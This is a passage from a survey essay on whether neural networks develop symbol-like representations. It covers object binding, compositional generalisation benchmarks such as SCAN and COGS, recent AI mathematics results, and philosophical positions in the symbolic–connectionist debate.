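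Real photographs have been harder for slot attention. *QASA* (2026) describes slot attention as a mainstream approach and credits DINOSAUR with making it work better on real images. DINOSAUR reconstructs features from a large pretrained vision model instead of pixels. According to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), other versions follow objects through video by also predicting motion or depth. That paper belongs to a line of work that uses such vectors to predict what will happen in a scene. But in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that slots still depend too much on low-level features such as colour and lack information about what the objects are. They add that researchers usually have to freeze the network that supplies the features, because the slots need a stable target to reconstruct.

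### Objects that nobody built in

DINOSAUR depends on a pretrained model's features, which suggests that those features already contain information about objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*. They trained a probe to judge from the vectors for two image patches whether both came from the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time on DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images, and 82.9 per cent on CLIP, which learns from captions.

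The probe reached only 76.3 per cent on MAE, a model of the same general design that learns by filling in missing patches. Training therefore matters more than architecture here. This result also raises a doubt about GLOM, because Hinton proposed to train it mainly by filling in missing regions, though with extra pressure to form islands.

To check whether the model was distinguishing individual objects or only kinds of object, such as cars and trees, Li and colleagues tried a picture of three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat. In the middle layers, DINOv2 increasingly separated the individual cars, but in later layers it grouped them as cars. The information about individuals seems to be a separate component of each patch's vector, rather like the binding identifiers that link Alice to France in a language model. When the researchers shuffled this component among the patches,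 a score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. They caution that this doesn't establish a causal link between binding and performance.

A probe can score well on pairs of patches even if the model doesn't have one vector for each object. A probe that first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments did worse than one that compared the patches directly. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that the signal that two patches belong to the same object is mostly local. The further apart the patches are, the less likely the probe is to connect them, so the signal is weaker for large objects. The probe also has more trouble separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. After accounting for size, the signal persists when an object is partly covered.

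Large vision models therefore form something like the beginnings of GLOM's islands, although they weren't designed to. The vectors for neighbouring patches of a dog carry related information, but those for its nose and tail don't clearly share a vector that the rest of the network could use as a symbol for the dog.

### Capsules, islands and slots as symbols

All three designs have an advantage over word embeddings because a network computes their vectors from an image, so if the dog in the picture moves, its vector changes. This satisfies Newell's definition of designation and gives a name something to attach to, as Harnad wanted. The designs differ more in the other jobs.

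| Job | Capsule | GLOM island | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same across uses | Same capsule for the same type of part | Same vector all over the object | Not which slot, which varies with the random start |
| Give access to more | To possible wholes, by matrices | To parts and wholes, by networks | To the object's features |
| Have an arbitrary form | Only in which capsule is active | No | Only in which slot is used |
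| Combine into structures | Intended, but not found in the 2017 design | Intended, but not yet shown to work | No, the slots are an unordered set |
| Be the value of a variable | No, each capsule has a fixed type | Yes, in principle | Yes, any object can fill any slot |

A capsule is most like a form for one kind of thing, with blanks for its position and size. A classical program can fill in as many copies of a form as it needs, so it can easily represent two noses side by side, but a capsule network has only the copies its designers gave it. GLOM would remove this limit and keep the tree, which makes it the most complete replacement for symbols of the three, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

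The evidence is strongest for slots, which also come closest to the variables in a production rule. The slot corresponds to ?x and its contents to the value, and a network that applies the same weights to every slot treats new and familiar objects the same way. Slot attention doesn't supply the rest of the expression. Given a picture of a dog chasing a cat, it can produce a vector for each animal, but another part of the network has to work out that the dog is chasing the cat.

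## Do networks generalise to new combinations as a symbol system would?

A program with the rule that turns (chase ?x ?y) into (flee ?y ?x) can apply it to new symbols, such as "wug" and "gorp", without further training. Language models contain filler-role codes and binding identifiers that could in principle be recombined just as freely, but a network with both could still fail on combinations missing from its training data. Researchers check for this by leaving certain combinations out of the training data and then testing the network on them.

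### Learning to jump

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network must translate commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP. The language's 13 words combine into 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for translation, and varied which commands they held back from training.

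| Commands held back for the test | Score of the best design |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All those that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All those that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, but on "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of command. Anyone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the networks almost never did. They succeeded when "turn left" took the place of "jump" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the training data included it in combination with other actions.

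The networks seem to have failed because nothing in training had pushed the vector for "jump" towards those for the other verbs. The vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine of 0.73, but the nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training data, the score on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 per cent. A system that had learned the rule "to do X twice, do X and then X again" wouldn't have needed the extra examples.

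Even a network that did well on "turn left" was oddly inconsistent. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reported that well-tuned networks with attention generalised to some degree on SCAN. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

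### A hedgehog as the object

Kim and Linzen (2020) designed a test closer to English, *COGS*, in which a network reads a sentence and writes out its meaning in logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

```
*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)
```

The numbers are word positions, counting from 0, and the asterisk marks "the". So x1 is a hedgehog, x2 is an act of eating, x1 did the eating and x4 was what it ate.

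In the training data, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but the test includes sentences where it is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 20 other kinds of gap between the training sentences and the new ones. The networks, which included transformers, got 96 to 99 per cent of new sentences right when there was no such gap, but only 16 to 35 per cent when there was. They did worst on new structures. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the networks got almost nothing right when such a phrase was the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". The passive was one of the easiest cases, and transformers that had seen a verb only in active sentences could interpret it almost perfectly in passive ones.

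A model can score low on this test because it has trouble with the logical notation rather than with the sentence. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the notation that strongly affected the results.

These networks were also trained only on the test's own 24,155 examples. A modern language model's training data contains the word "hedgehog" in every grammatical position, so it is hard to test the model on a combination of ordinary words that it has not seen. Later tests therefore rely heavily on invented words.

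### Practising on many small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer and changed how they trained it. They gave it 100,000 small problems, each in a different miniature language. In the language they used to test people, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words act on their neighbours:

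- "dax fep" is red, red, red
- "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green
- "dax kiki lug" is blue, red

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green, because "kiki" reverses the order of whatever is on either side of it.

The network receives up to 14 worked examples and a question, and answers without changing its weights. The meaning of "fep" changes from one problem to the next, so memorising it is useless, and training favours a network that works out the meanings from the examples and combines them. This fits the finding that small networks learn abstract rules when their training data are diverse. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar result with colours and animals. After this kind of training, a network could handle pairs that weren't among its examples, and like people, it did better when similar examples were grouped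 in blocks.

Twenty-five people gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time. The network was right 82.4 per cent of the time when it sampled answers from its probabilities. The best copy of the network was always right when it gave its most probable answer. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent.

The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one circle for each word. This was partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate at which people make them. A symbolic model that knew the rules but sometimes lapsed in the same ways predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The experiment shows that a network can match people on this task, but not that people solve it as the network does. The network predicted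 people's answers better than the symbolic model on another task, in which people guessed the meanings of words without seeing any examples.

Lake and Baroni then adapted the method to the older tests by shuffling the meanings of words between problems, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one problem. The error rate fell to 0.22 per cent on the "jump" test and 0.87 per cent on the COGS sentences that put known words in new positions. The error rate was 100 per cent on SCAN's longer sequences and on the new sentence structures in COGS.

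Lake and Baroni presented their work as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that networks don't explain why thought is systematic. They acknowledged that the method doesn't generalise to problems unlike the ones the network has practised.

### Newer tests, and people

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the 2023 method again. In its training problems, no function word could produce more than eight circles, so "repeat five times" was within the training range but "repeat nine times" was not. They found that the network struggled with rules even slightly outside this range and was unsystematic on many problems inside it. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. A copy of the network scored 95.2 per cent on 2,000 new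 questions, but further tests showed that the training did not guarantee systematic behaviour, even within its own range.

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even perfect behaviour wouldn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine could handle all four by storing them as a list, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker who has aRb also has bRa. This is a fair objection to treating a test score as an explanation. To answer it, researchers would need evidence about how a network produces its outputs.

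The human standard for generalisation varies by task. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who met a new verb in active sentences almost always extended it to passive ones, even when they had no clue to its meaning. With the coloured circles, people were right only about four times in five. People thus seem to apply grammar they have used since childhood almost perfectly, but to make more mistakes with rules they learned a few minutes ago.

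Language models show a similar contrast between familiar and new vocabulary. In *DecompSR* (2025), a model reads where several things are and works out the relative position of two of them. In one version, the model sees examples in both English and nonsense words, then is tested on problems where nonsense words replace the English ones.

| Steps of reasoning | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
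|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

The rules are the same in both vocabularies, so the drop looks like a serious failure of systematicity, but much of it probably comes from failing to learn the new words, because it is already large with one step, when there is hardly anything to combine. Both models are also much weaker than today's, and without human scores on the same problems it's hard to say how far below people they were.

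### A regular code with a gap in it

McCoy and colleagues raise a puzzle about their own results. If a network represents sentences by binding words to roles, it should be able to bind "hedgehog" to the role of object even if it has only seen hedgehogs as subjects. Yet networks often fail at this. Soulos and colleagues had found filler-role codes in recurrent networks trained on SCAN, the same general type of network that had failed on the command "jump twice". The DISCOVER tests with missing pairs don't resolve the puzzle, because the pairs were withheld only from the formula, not from the network.

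They suggest that a network may develop a compositional code only for the combinations it meets in training. To show how this is possible, they use a thought experiment in which word2vec's arithmetic with "king" and "queen" works perfectly. Word2vec is just a lookup table, and nothing in its design makes related words have related rows.

In the earlier toy example, king − man + woman came to (3, 9). Suppose training gives "queen" exactly that row. If we remove every occurrence of "queen" from the training text and the other three rows come out the same, the arithmetic still gives (3, 9). But the row for "queen" is never adjusted, so it keeps its random starting numbers, perhaps (−0.3, 0.2). Although the code is perfectly regular for the words in the training text, word2vec has no procedure for building the row for "queen" from the other three.

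The "jump" test fits this explanation well. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) also links the failure to the network not learning a vector for the new verb similar to those of known verbs. "Hedgehog" fits less well, since training has already shaped its row and the network only has to use it in another position. A transformer applies the same weights to every noun, so it can get the new combination right, and sometimes does. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to networks more complex than a lookup table.

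*Training Neural Networks to Encode Symbols Enables Combinatorial Generalization* (Vankov and Bowers, 2019) describes an earlier recurrent network that could repeat lists of six letters about as well as people can. But when researchers trained it without ever putting A first, it did poorly on lists that began with A. The model's designers replied that people would fail too if they had learned letters that way.

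Vankov and Bowers trained ordinary networks to answer a question and also to write out explicitly which symbol filled which role. These networks generalised to new combinations in both outputs, whereas networks trained only to answer the question did not. As with the miniature languages, standard networks became more systematic when their training rewarded systematic behaviour.

There is also some evidence that networks generalise better when their vectors for combinations are easier to predict from the vectors for the parts. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measured this predictability in small transformers on SCAN-like tasks and found that it was related to how well the networks handled new combinations.

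### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026, general-purpose language models settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Mathematics should suit a symbol system better than any other subject, because a formal proof is a series of expressions, each following from earlier ones by a rule.

A language model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Another polynomial map undoes this one by taking (x, y) to (x, y − x²). According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can always be undone by another if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's slopes, is the same non-zero number everywhere. The model found a map that meets this condition but can't be undone, with a formula short enough to fit in a tweet. A language model also disproved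 the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for around 80 years and is about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

The models can't have memorised these answers, because nobody knew them. The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen (2026) discusses both results in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* and argues that they follow the vision connectionists set out in the 1980s. On this view, people have no built-in symbol system and learn formal reasoning with effort. They write symbols down to break a hard inference into small steps they can see directly, and with practice they learn to do some of these steps in their heads. Code, algebra software and proof checkers are tools of the same kind as written symbols.

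Part of Lampinen's evidence is how often people get mathematics wrong. In one of his experiments, people worked through examples of cyclic groups, which are like arithmetic on a clock face, and then scored near chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians publish errors too, and the Jacobian conjecture was notorious for failed proofs. Lampinen thinks these mistakes would be surprising if human reasoning rested on a classical symbol system. He also cites mathematicians who say they rely on intuition to decide what to try, and Terence Tao's remark that the counterexample was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

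The rest of Lampinen's evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system reached the silver-medal standard by searching for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean. A year later, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. He concludes that symbol systems are useful to an intelligent system but "are not the intelligence itself".

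Marcus draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the use of such tools. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count the 2024 Olympiad systems as neuro-symbolic, meaning that they combine networks with symbolic reasoning. They also count a chatbot that looks up the distance from Chicago to Tokyo in Wolfram Alpha or runs code to do a calculation. They complain that companies don't always acknowledge this, so people credit the network with reasoning that it can't do alone. Marcus had argued in a 2025 post that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" the hybrid approach. Belle and Marcus think that reliable reasoning will need a solver separate from the language model, because logic has to give the same result when names or variables change, and such changes can cause language models to make mistakes. They leave open whether a Python interpreter counts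 as neuro-symbolic in the same way as a logic solver.

The 2025 Olympiad result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a separate solver is unavoidable. But it doesn't show that removing Lean caused the improvement, because language models also had another year of development. Lampinen acknowledges that the full details of the 2026 results aren't public, and that the models probably wrote equations or even programs along the way. His argument from human error is also weaker than it seems, because a symbol system with a small or unreliable memory would make mistakes too.

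Some of the disagreement is about whether to classify the whole system or only the network. If a network proposes an idea and a program checks it, Marcus can call the combination a hybrid while Lampinen says that the intelligence is in the network, and no experiment would settle which description is right.

Researchers could still test what the tools contribute by giving the same model the same open problems with and without code and proof checkers. A lower score without them wouldn't be enough to support Marcus, because mathematicians would also do worse without paper. The type of failure would matter more, and the result would support Lampinen if the model still found promising maps but made mistakes in the algebra. Marcus would have the better case if the model stopped finding them because the good ideas had come from a program searching thousands of candidates.

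The errors would also test Lampinen's prediction that networks, like people, reason better about familiar content, even after long practice with symbols. If a model without tools did equally well whatever the names and subject matter, that would count against his prediction and suggest that the network had learned something close to a symbol system. That result wouldn't support the claim that the solver has to be separate from the network.

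## What would a reconciliation of the two accounts require?

A network that reasoned equally well about any subject matter would be close to a symbol system, but researchers disagree about what this closeness means. Eliminativists think that networks make symbols dispensable. Implementationalists think that a successful network must implement a symbol system exactly. Limitivists think that networks approach symbol systems without becoming them.

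### Doing without symbols

The best-known eliminativists are David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the connectionist revival of the 1980s. One of their main examples was the English past tense. "Walk" becomes "walked" by a rule and "go" becomes "went" as an exception, but "keep", "sleep" and "weep" follow a small pattern of their own. A symbolic theory needs the rule, a list of exceptions, and an account of the patterns within the list. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a single network to produce all these forms. To the extent that it succeeds, "add -ed" describes much of what the network does, but no part of the network contains that rule.

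Rumelhart wrote that one underlying process should produce both rule-like and exceptional behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such claims were trivial unless they specified a level of description. The atoms in a speaker's brain also produce both "walked" and "went", but this doesn't show that grammar has no rules.

In *Letting structure emerge* (2010), McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues described the structured entities in rival theories as abstractions that are "occasionally useful but often misleading", with no real basis in the processes that produce language and thought. In the 1980s, McClelland had taken a milder view, writing that connectionists generally accepted the computer metaphor as a useful approximate description of the large-scale structure of thought, and a limitivist could agree with that. In his Noema essay, Marcus quotes Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 book as denying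 that symbols are "of the essence of human computation", but the sentence he quotes from is about Turing machines and recursion.

### Implementing them exactly

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for implementationalism was systematicity, but they also responded to the advantages that connectionists claimed for networks, such as speed, resistance to damage and gradual rather than sudden failure. They suggested asking whether an ordinary computer's hardware has the same properties. A VAX, a common computer at the time, could run a program one step at a time while electrical activity continued throughout almost the entire machine. Parallel activity in the brain is therefore compatible with thought being a sequence of symbolic steps. Exact rules can also produce variable behaviour, for instance when an expert system uses probabilities to choose which rule to apply.

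McCoy and colleagues count Marcus as an implementationalist too, although he has spent much of his career arguing for hybrids.

### Approaching a limit

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the fullest statement of limitivism. Smolensky held that a network implements a program only if the program completely and exactly describes what the network does at the higher level, as a Lisp program does for the computer that runs it. He thought that networks had a looser relation to symbolic theories, which he called refinement.

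Smolensky compared symbolic and connectionist accounts to Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory. Newtonian mechanics isn't literally true, because quantum theory has no perfectly rigid bodies or fully determinate positions. But quantum theory implies that Newton's laws hold approximately for large, slow objects, so physicists can explain things with those laws and know where they will fail. Likewise, Smolensky expected symbolic theories to work well when people consciously follow rules, but only roughly when they rely on intuition.

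The position gets its name partly from the limits in which the approximation becomes exact. Smolensky mentioned several, including more units, stronger connections, more time to learn, and less overlap between the vectors in memory. Attention shows how stronger connections can have this effect. Doubling the scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cats" and "chased" raises the weight on "dog" from 84 to 98 per cent, and multiplying them by five raises it to 99.995 per cent. The result approaches exact retrieval, but with finite scores "cats" always keeps some weight.

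Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a theory that combined structured representations with associative processes, but they called it utopian because they knew of no serious proposal for putting constituent structure into networks. Smolensky's tensor products were meant to provide that structure.

In responses published with the article, some commentators overlooked the middle position. Touretzky thought that Smolensky had defined eliminativism, while another commentator took him for a strong implementationalist. Smolensky called the assumption that these are the only two options "the extremist fallacy". He also described a revisionist position in which the mind is a symbolic engine that delegates tasks such as perception and memory to networks. Some of today's hybrid systems divide the work similarly.

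### What each position predicts

The tensor product formula reproduces GPT-OSS's behaviour closely but not perfectly, and about one in ten of McCoy and colleagues' edits failed. The two accounts explain such results differently.

| Position | Why the fit is imperfect | What to expect of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Symbols are only a rough summary of the network | They depend on similarity and frequency, and the fit gets much worse outside tidy tasks |
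| Implementationalism | Noise hides an exact code, or researchers have described the code wrongly | They come from limited memory or faults in the medium, not from the rules |
| Limitivism | The code itself is approximate | They become rarer as the network approaches the relevant limit |

McCoy and colleagues take the failed edits as support for limitivism. But even in a network with exact symbols, an edit can fail because researchers chose the wrong role or estimated its vector badly. Their stronger evidence is that decoders often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones.

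Limitivism is hard to test until someone says which limit matters. McCoy and colleagues leave this open, and their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited network size, perfect numerical precision and the absence of noise. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that training is a better candidate than size, at least for the task they studied. Further training eventually led their networks to represent a rule abstractly, while extra layers made a shortcut more likely at first.

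Implementationalism is hard to test for a different reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed behaviour to an interaction between symbols and the medium that carries them, so a defender can blame any error on the medium. This explanation is reasonable for random slips but less convincing when errors depend on content, as they do for people and language models, which both reason better about some subjects than others. The defender would have to explain why faults in the medium depend on what the symbols mean.

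### Different levels of analysis

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose to resolve the debate by placing symbols and networks at different levels. They use the three levels from David Marr's *Vision* (1982). The computational level specifies the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps that lead to a solution, and the implementation level specifies how these are physically realised.

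Adding 2 and 3 can be described at three levels. At the computational level, the answer must be 5. At the algorithmic level, a Turing machine might join two rows of marks, while a person might remember the answer. At the implementation level, the machine uses transistors and the person uses neurons. Arithmetic describes the problem equally well in both cases, so a symbolic description of a problem doesn't show whether the system solving it uses symbols.

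Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now have three abilities that used to be among the best evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level.

One requirement is compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, although Shakespearean verse and that proof probably never appeared together in training. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. But in the studies that Griffiths and colleagues review, models sometimes attached a property to the wrong object, and a misspelling or a change of tone could lead them to answer a dangerous request. People aren't perfectly systematic either, and what they know about the world interferes with their judgements of whether an argument is valid.

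Productivity is the ability to keep producing and understanding new structures. About 67 per cent of GPT-2's generated sentences had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. Language in principle has no longest sentence, but many networks do badly on inputs longer than those they were trained on. However, people also lose track of deeply nested sentences, and linguists usually attribute this to memory rather than grammar.

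The third ability depends on inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over another. Suppose two learners see that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string. One might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid because its numbers are consecutive too, while the other might guess "3,4 -> 3" because it shares more characters with the example. Until recently, only symbolic models could reproduce people's inductive biases.

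Networks can now acquire such biases through meta-learning, in which they practise on many small problems, as Lake and Baroni's network did with miniature languages. For example, a network might practise learning categories from pictures. If the right answers always depend on shape, it will learn to sort new categories by shape too. If the answers for the same pictures depended on colour, it would learn to sort by colour. The remaining gap is in the amount of data. Language models train on trillions of words, while people need an estimated 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that amount are much less impressive.

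Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer evidence that the mind computes with symbols, because networks without built-in symbols have the same abilities. They don't claim that networks match human thought in every respect. They think symbolic systems remain important at the computational level, because logic and grammar describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve.

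This conclusion depends on the networks not having developed symbols themselves. Griffiths and colleagues allow that they may have, and write that support for symbols could come from learning how networks produce these abilities. McCoy, one of the five authors, has since reported with other colleagues that "neural symbols" play a central part in the representations of language models. If networks regularly develop approximately symbolic codes when they acquire these abilities, the abilities are again some evidence that the mind has such codes. This evidence is weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because brains differ from artificial networks and may produce the same abilities in another way.

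### Learning from symbol users

One objection is that the networks got their abilities from people who already had symbols. Their training data include language, mathematics and computer code, and developers also use symbolic checkers to reward correct reasoning. A critic can say that the networks show what a learner can recover from the products of symbolic thought, but not what it takes to create those products.

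Griffiths and colleagues accept the point about the data but use it to support their own view. Networks behave like human thinkers only after training on the output of symbolic systems, so any explanation of their behaviour has to mention those systems.

The objection limits what we can learn from language models about the origin of human abilities. It is a much weaker argument about mechanisms, because a network's vectors either have a symbolic structure or don't, whatever the network learned from. Children also learn from people who already use language, although they hear far fewer words than language models are trained on.

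### Objects and relations from pixels

Some researchers would rather build networks that learn symbol-like representations than look for them in existing networks. Garnelo and Shanahan (2019), in *Reconciling deep learning with symbolic artificial intelligence*, start from a central claim of classical AI, that intelligence comes from manipulating representations whose elements stand for objects and relations. If this is right, they argue, deep learning needs networks that discover objects and relations in raw data and represent them in a form that later processing can use.

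Classical statements are attractive mainly because they can be reused. For example, (left-of cup plate) is useful for any task in which it matters where the cup is. But a programmer usually had to choose the objects and relations by hand. Shanahan and colleagues hoped that a network that learned reusable statements could apply them to each new task and so accumulate knowledge over its lifetime.

*An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (Shanahan, Nikiforou et al., 2020) describes a network that forms such statements from pixels. The network learned reusable representations by training on simple visual tasks about how objects are related.

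Other attempts to build structure into networks, including slot attention, have gone further with objects than with relations. Building structure in is less necessary if large networks develop it anyway, as language models seem to do. The best remaining reason to build it in is that it might let a network learn from less data.

### Symbols that come in degrees

Smolensky's later work makes the symbols themselves continuous. In a gradient symbol system, a role can hold a weighted blend of fillers, and a filler can occupy a blend of roles.

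Suppose someone has read "The dogs chased the cats because they" and thinks that "they" probably refers to the dogs. A classical program has to choose one reading or store two separate analyses. A gradient system could make the subject of the new clause 0.8 dogs and 0.2 cats. If dogs is (0, 3) and cats is (2, 0), the blend is

0.8 × (0, 3) + 0.2 × (2, 0) = (0.4, 2.4)

Binding this to the subject vector (1, 1) gives a table with the rows (0.4, 0.4) and (2.4, 2.4). Unbinding the subject returns (0.4, 2.4), which still contains both weights, since 0.4 is a fifth of 2 and 2.4 is four-fifths of 3. If the next words are "ran away", the system can move most of the weight to cats without building a new structure.

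However, a blend can coincide with the vector for another filler. If the vector for foxes were (1, 1.5), for example, it would be identical to an equal blend of cats and dogs. A system can avoid this by making its filler vectors linearly independent, but it then needs at least as many dimensions as fillers. A blend also doesn't show whether the system is unsure which animals are meant or is representing something partway between the two.

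McCoy and colleagues tested only formulas in which each filler and role is either present or absent. They think allowing blends could help explain why language models are so good with natural language, where much of the structure isn't all-or-nothing. A formula with blends would have more numbers to adjust, so it would probably fit better even if networks didn't use blends. To show that they do, researchers would need to test the formula on combinations left out of the fitting, or change a weight and check whether the model's interpretation shifts by the predicted amount.

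### Five requirements

A reconciliation would need researchers to agree on a definition of "symbol", or at least to agree to specify which of a symbol's functions they are discussing. They have not yet done so. Vera and Simon's definition covers the hidden units of a steering network, LeCun and his co-authors' definition excludes every embedding, and the study of variables in Llama uses a definition that only some of the model's circuits meet.

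The definition would also have to say how far a symbol system can deviate from its rules. A reasonable test is whether the symbolic account leaves out a part of how the system works that explains its errors. A computer still counts as manipulating symbols when a stray particle flips a bit in its memory, because the particle has nothing to do with how the program works. But if a network confuses two patients because their vectors are similar, that similarity is part of how the network works, and a description that mentions only symbols is incomplete.

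There would also have to be an account of how networks compute structured codes and use them. McCoy and colleagues list both questions as open. One lead they mention is the work of Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, who connected the memory of transformers with tensor products. Suppose an attention head used its scores directly instead of first converting them into weights that add up to 1. For a query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, its output would be

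Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ) q

The sum in brackets on the right is a tensor product representation in which the values are fillers and the keys are roles. Multiplying it by the query unbinds a filler. If cats (2, 0) has the key (1, 1) and dogs (0, 3) has the key (1, −1), the query (1, 1) gives them scores of 2 and 0, so the output is (4, 0), or twice the vector for cats. The same calculation finds the subject of "cats chase dogs". If the scores were converted to weights in the usual way, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12 and the output would be (1.76, 0.36), which is still mostly the vector for cats.

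Attention can therefore read from something very like a tensor product. But in this example the bindings are spread over several tokens, whereas McCoy and colleagues found many bindings packed into single vectors. Nobody has shown in detail how a transformer packs them. The circuits in Llama explain how a model uses a variable, but only in short, simple problems.

A reconciliation would also have to explain why the vectors deviate from exact structure. McCoy and colleagues say the deviations might be noise, but think it more likely that they let a network combine rule-like processing with the statistical, less rigid side of language. One could test this by replacing a model's vectors with the formula's while the model processes ordinary prose. If the deviations are noise, the model should predict the next word as well as before, or even better. If they make the model flexible, it should still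 track who did what to whom but get worse at things like idiom and tone. The experiments on GPT-OSS couldn't distinguish these possibilities because they used tasks with strict rules. Even with ordinary prose, worse performance could also result from choosing the wrong roles for the formula.

McCoy and colleagues add that even an exact symbol system might benefit from running on a network, because it could tolerate noise and learn by small adjustments to its weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call noise tolerance an implementation detail. Learning is harder to dismiss this way, since a theory of the mind should explain how people acquire their abilities.

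A reconciliation would also have to explain where the structure comes from. Marcus divides systems into those that have symbol manipulation from the start, those that can learn it, and those that can't. In 2022 he put deep learning in the last group, with some caveats. The variables in Llama and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that language models belong in the second. He also argued that some learning mechanism must be innate, which nobody disputes, and that infants recognise abstract patterns before they have much experience.

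That second argument still counts somewhat against using language models to explain human development. Networks trained on the amount of language a child hears, or on video recorded from a child's point of view, did not yet have strong symbolic abilities when Griffiths and colleagues reviewed them. Small networks can learn the ABA rule without any human text, but researchers used that rule to generate their training data. Vision models provide more independent evidence, because DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images to tell which patches belong to the same object, though this ability falls far short of manipulating symbols.

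Finally, the structure inside a network should predict how the network behaves with new combinations. At present it often does not, since networks can have regular codes and still fail when "hedgehog" first appears as an object. To help locate the problem, researchers could train a network without any sentences that have "hedgehog" as the object, fit the formula to its other vectors, and use the formula to calculate the missing vector. If the network's decoder succeeded with the formula's vector but failed with the encoder's, the decoder could handle the new combination but the encoder had failed to build it. If the decoder failed with both, it had probably learned to use only familiar combinations.

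### Is the dispute about words?

Several philosophers have suggested that there isn't much to reconcile. In a commentary on Smolensky's article, Robert Van Gulick argued that the two approaches conflict only if we demand an exact and complete description of the mind. The brain probably doesn't match any formal model exactly. Without that demand, a network that roughly matches the brain could also implement a symbolic model that describes it at a higher level.

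In another commentary, Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton compared the two levels to signing your name and entering into a contract. Someone enters into the contract by signing, and it would be odd to ask which they really did. A brain might likewise manipulate symbols by carrying out subsymbolic computations. Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought there was "little left to argue about" once connectionists admitted that the cognitive level has principles of its own.

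Some of the dispute is clearly about terminology, including whether a network that has learned to manipulate symbols counts as a hybrid. Smolensky agreed with Van Gulick that it matters which level has the most useful generalisations. But he thought exactness also mattered because it affects what researchers do next. Given a symbolic program that understands sentences, an implementationalist looks for networks that can carry out its basic operations. A limitivist asks which parts of human performance the program misses, and whether a network could capture them by solving the problem differently.

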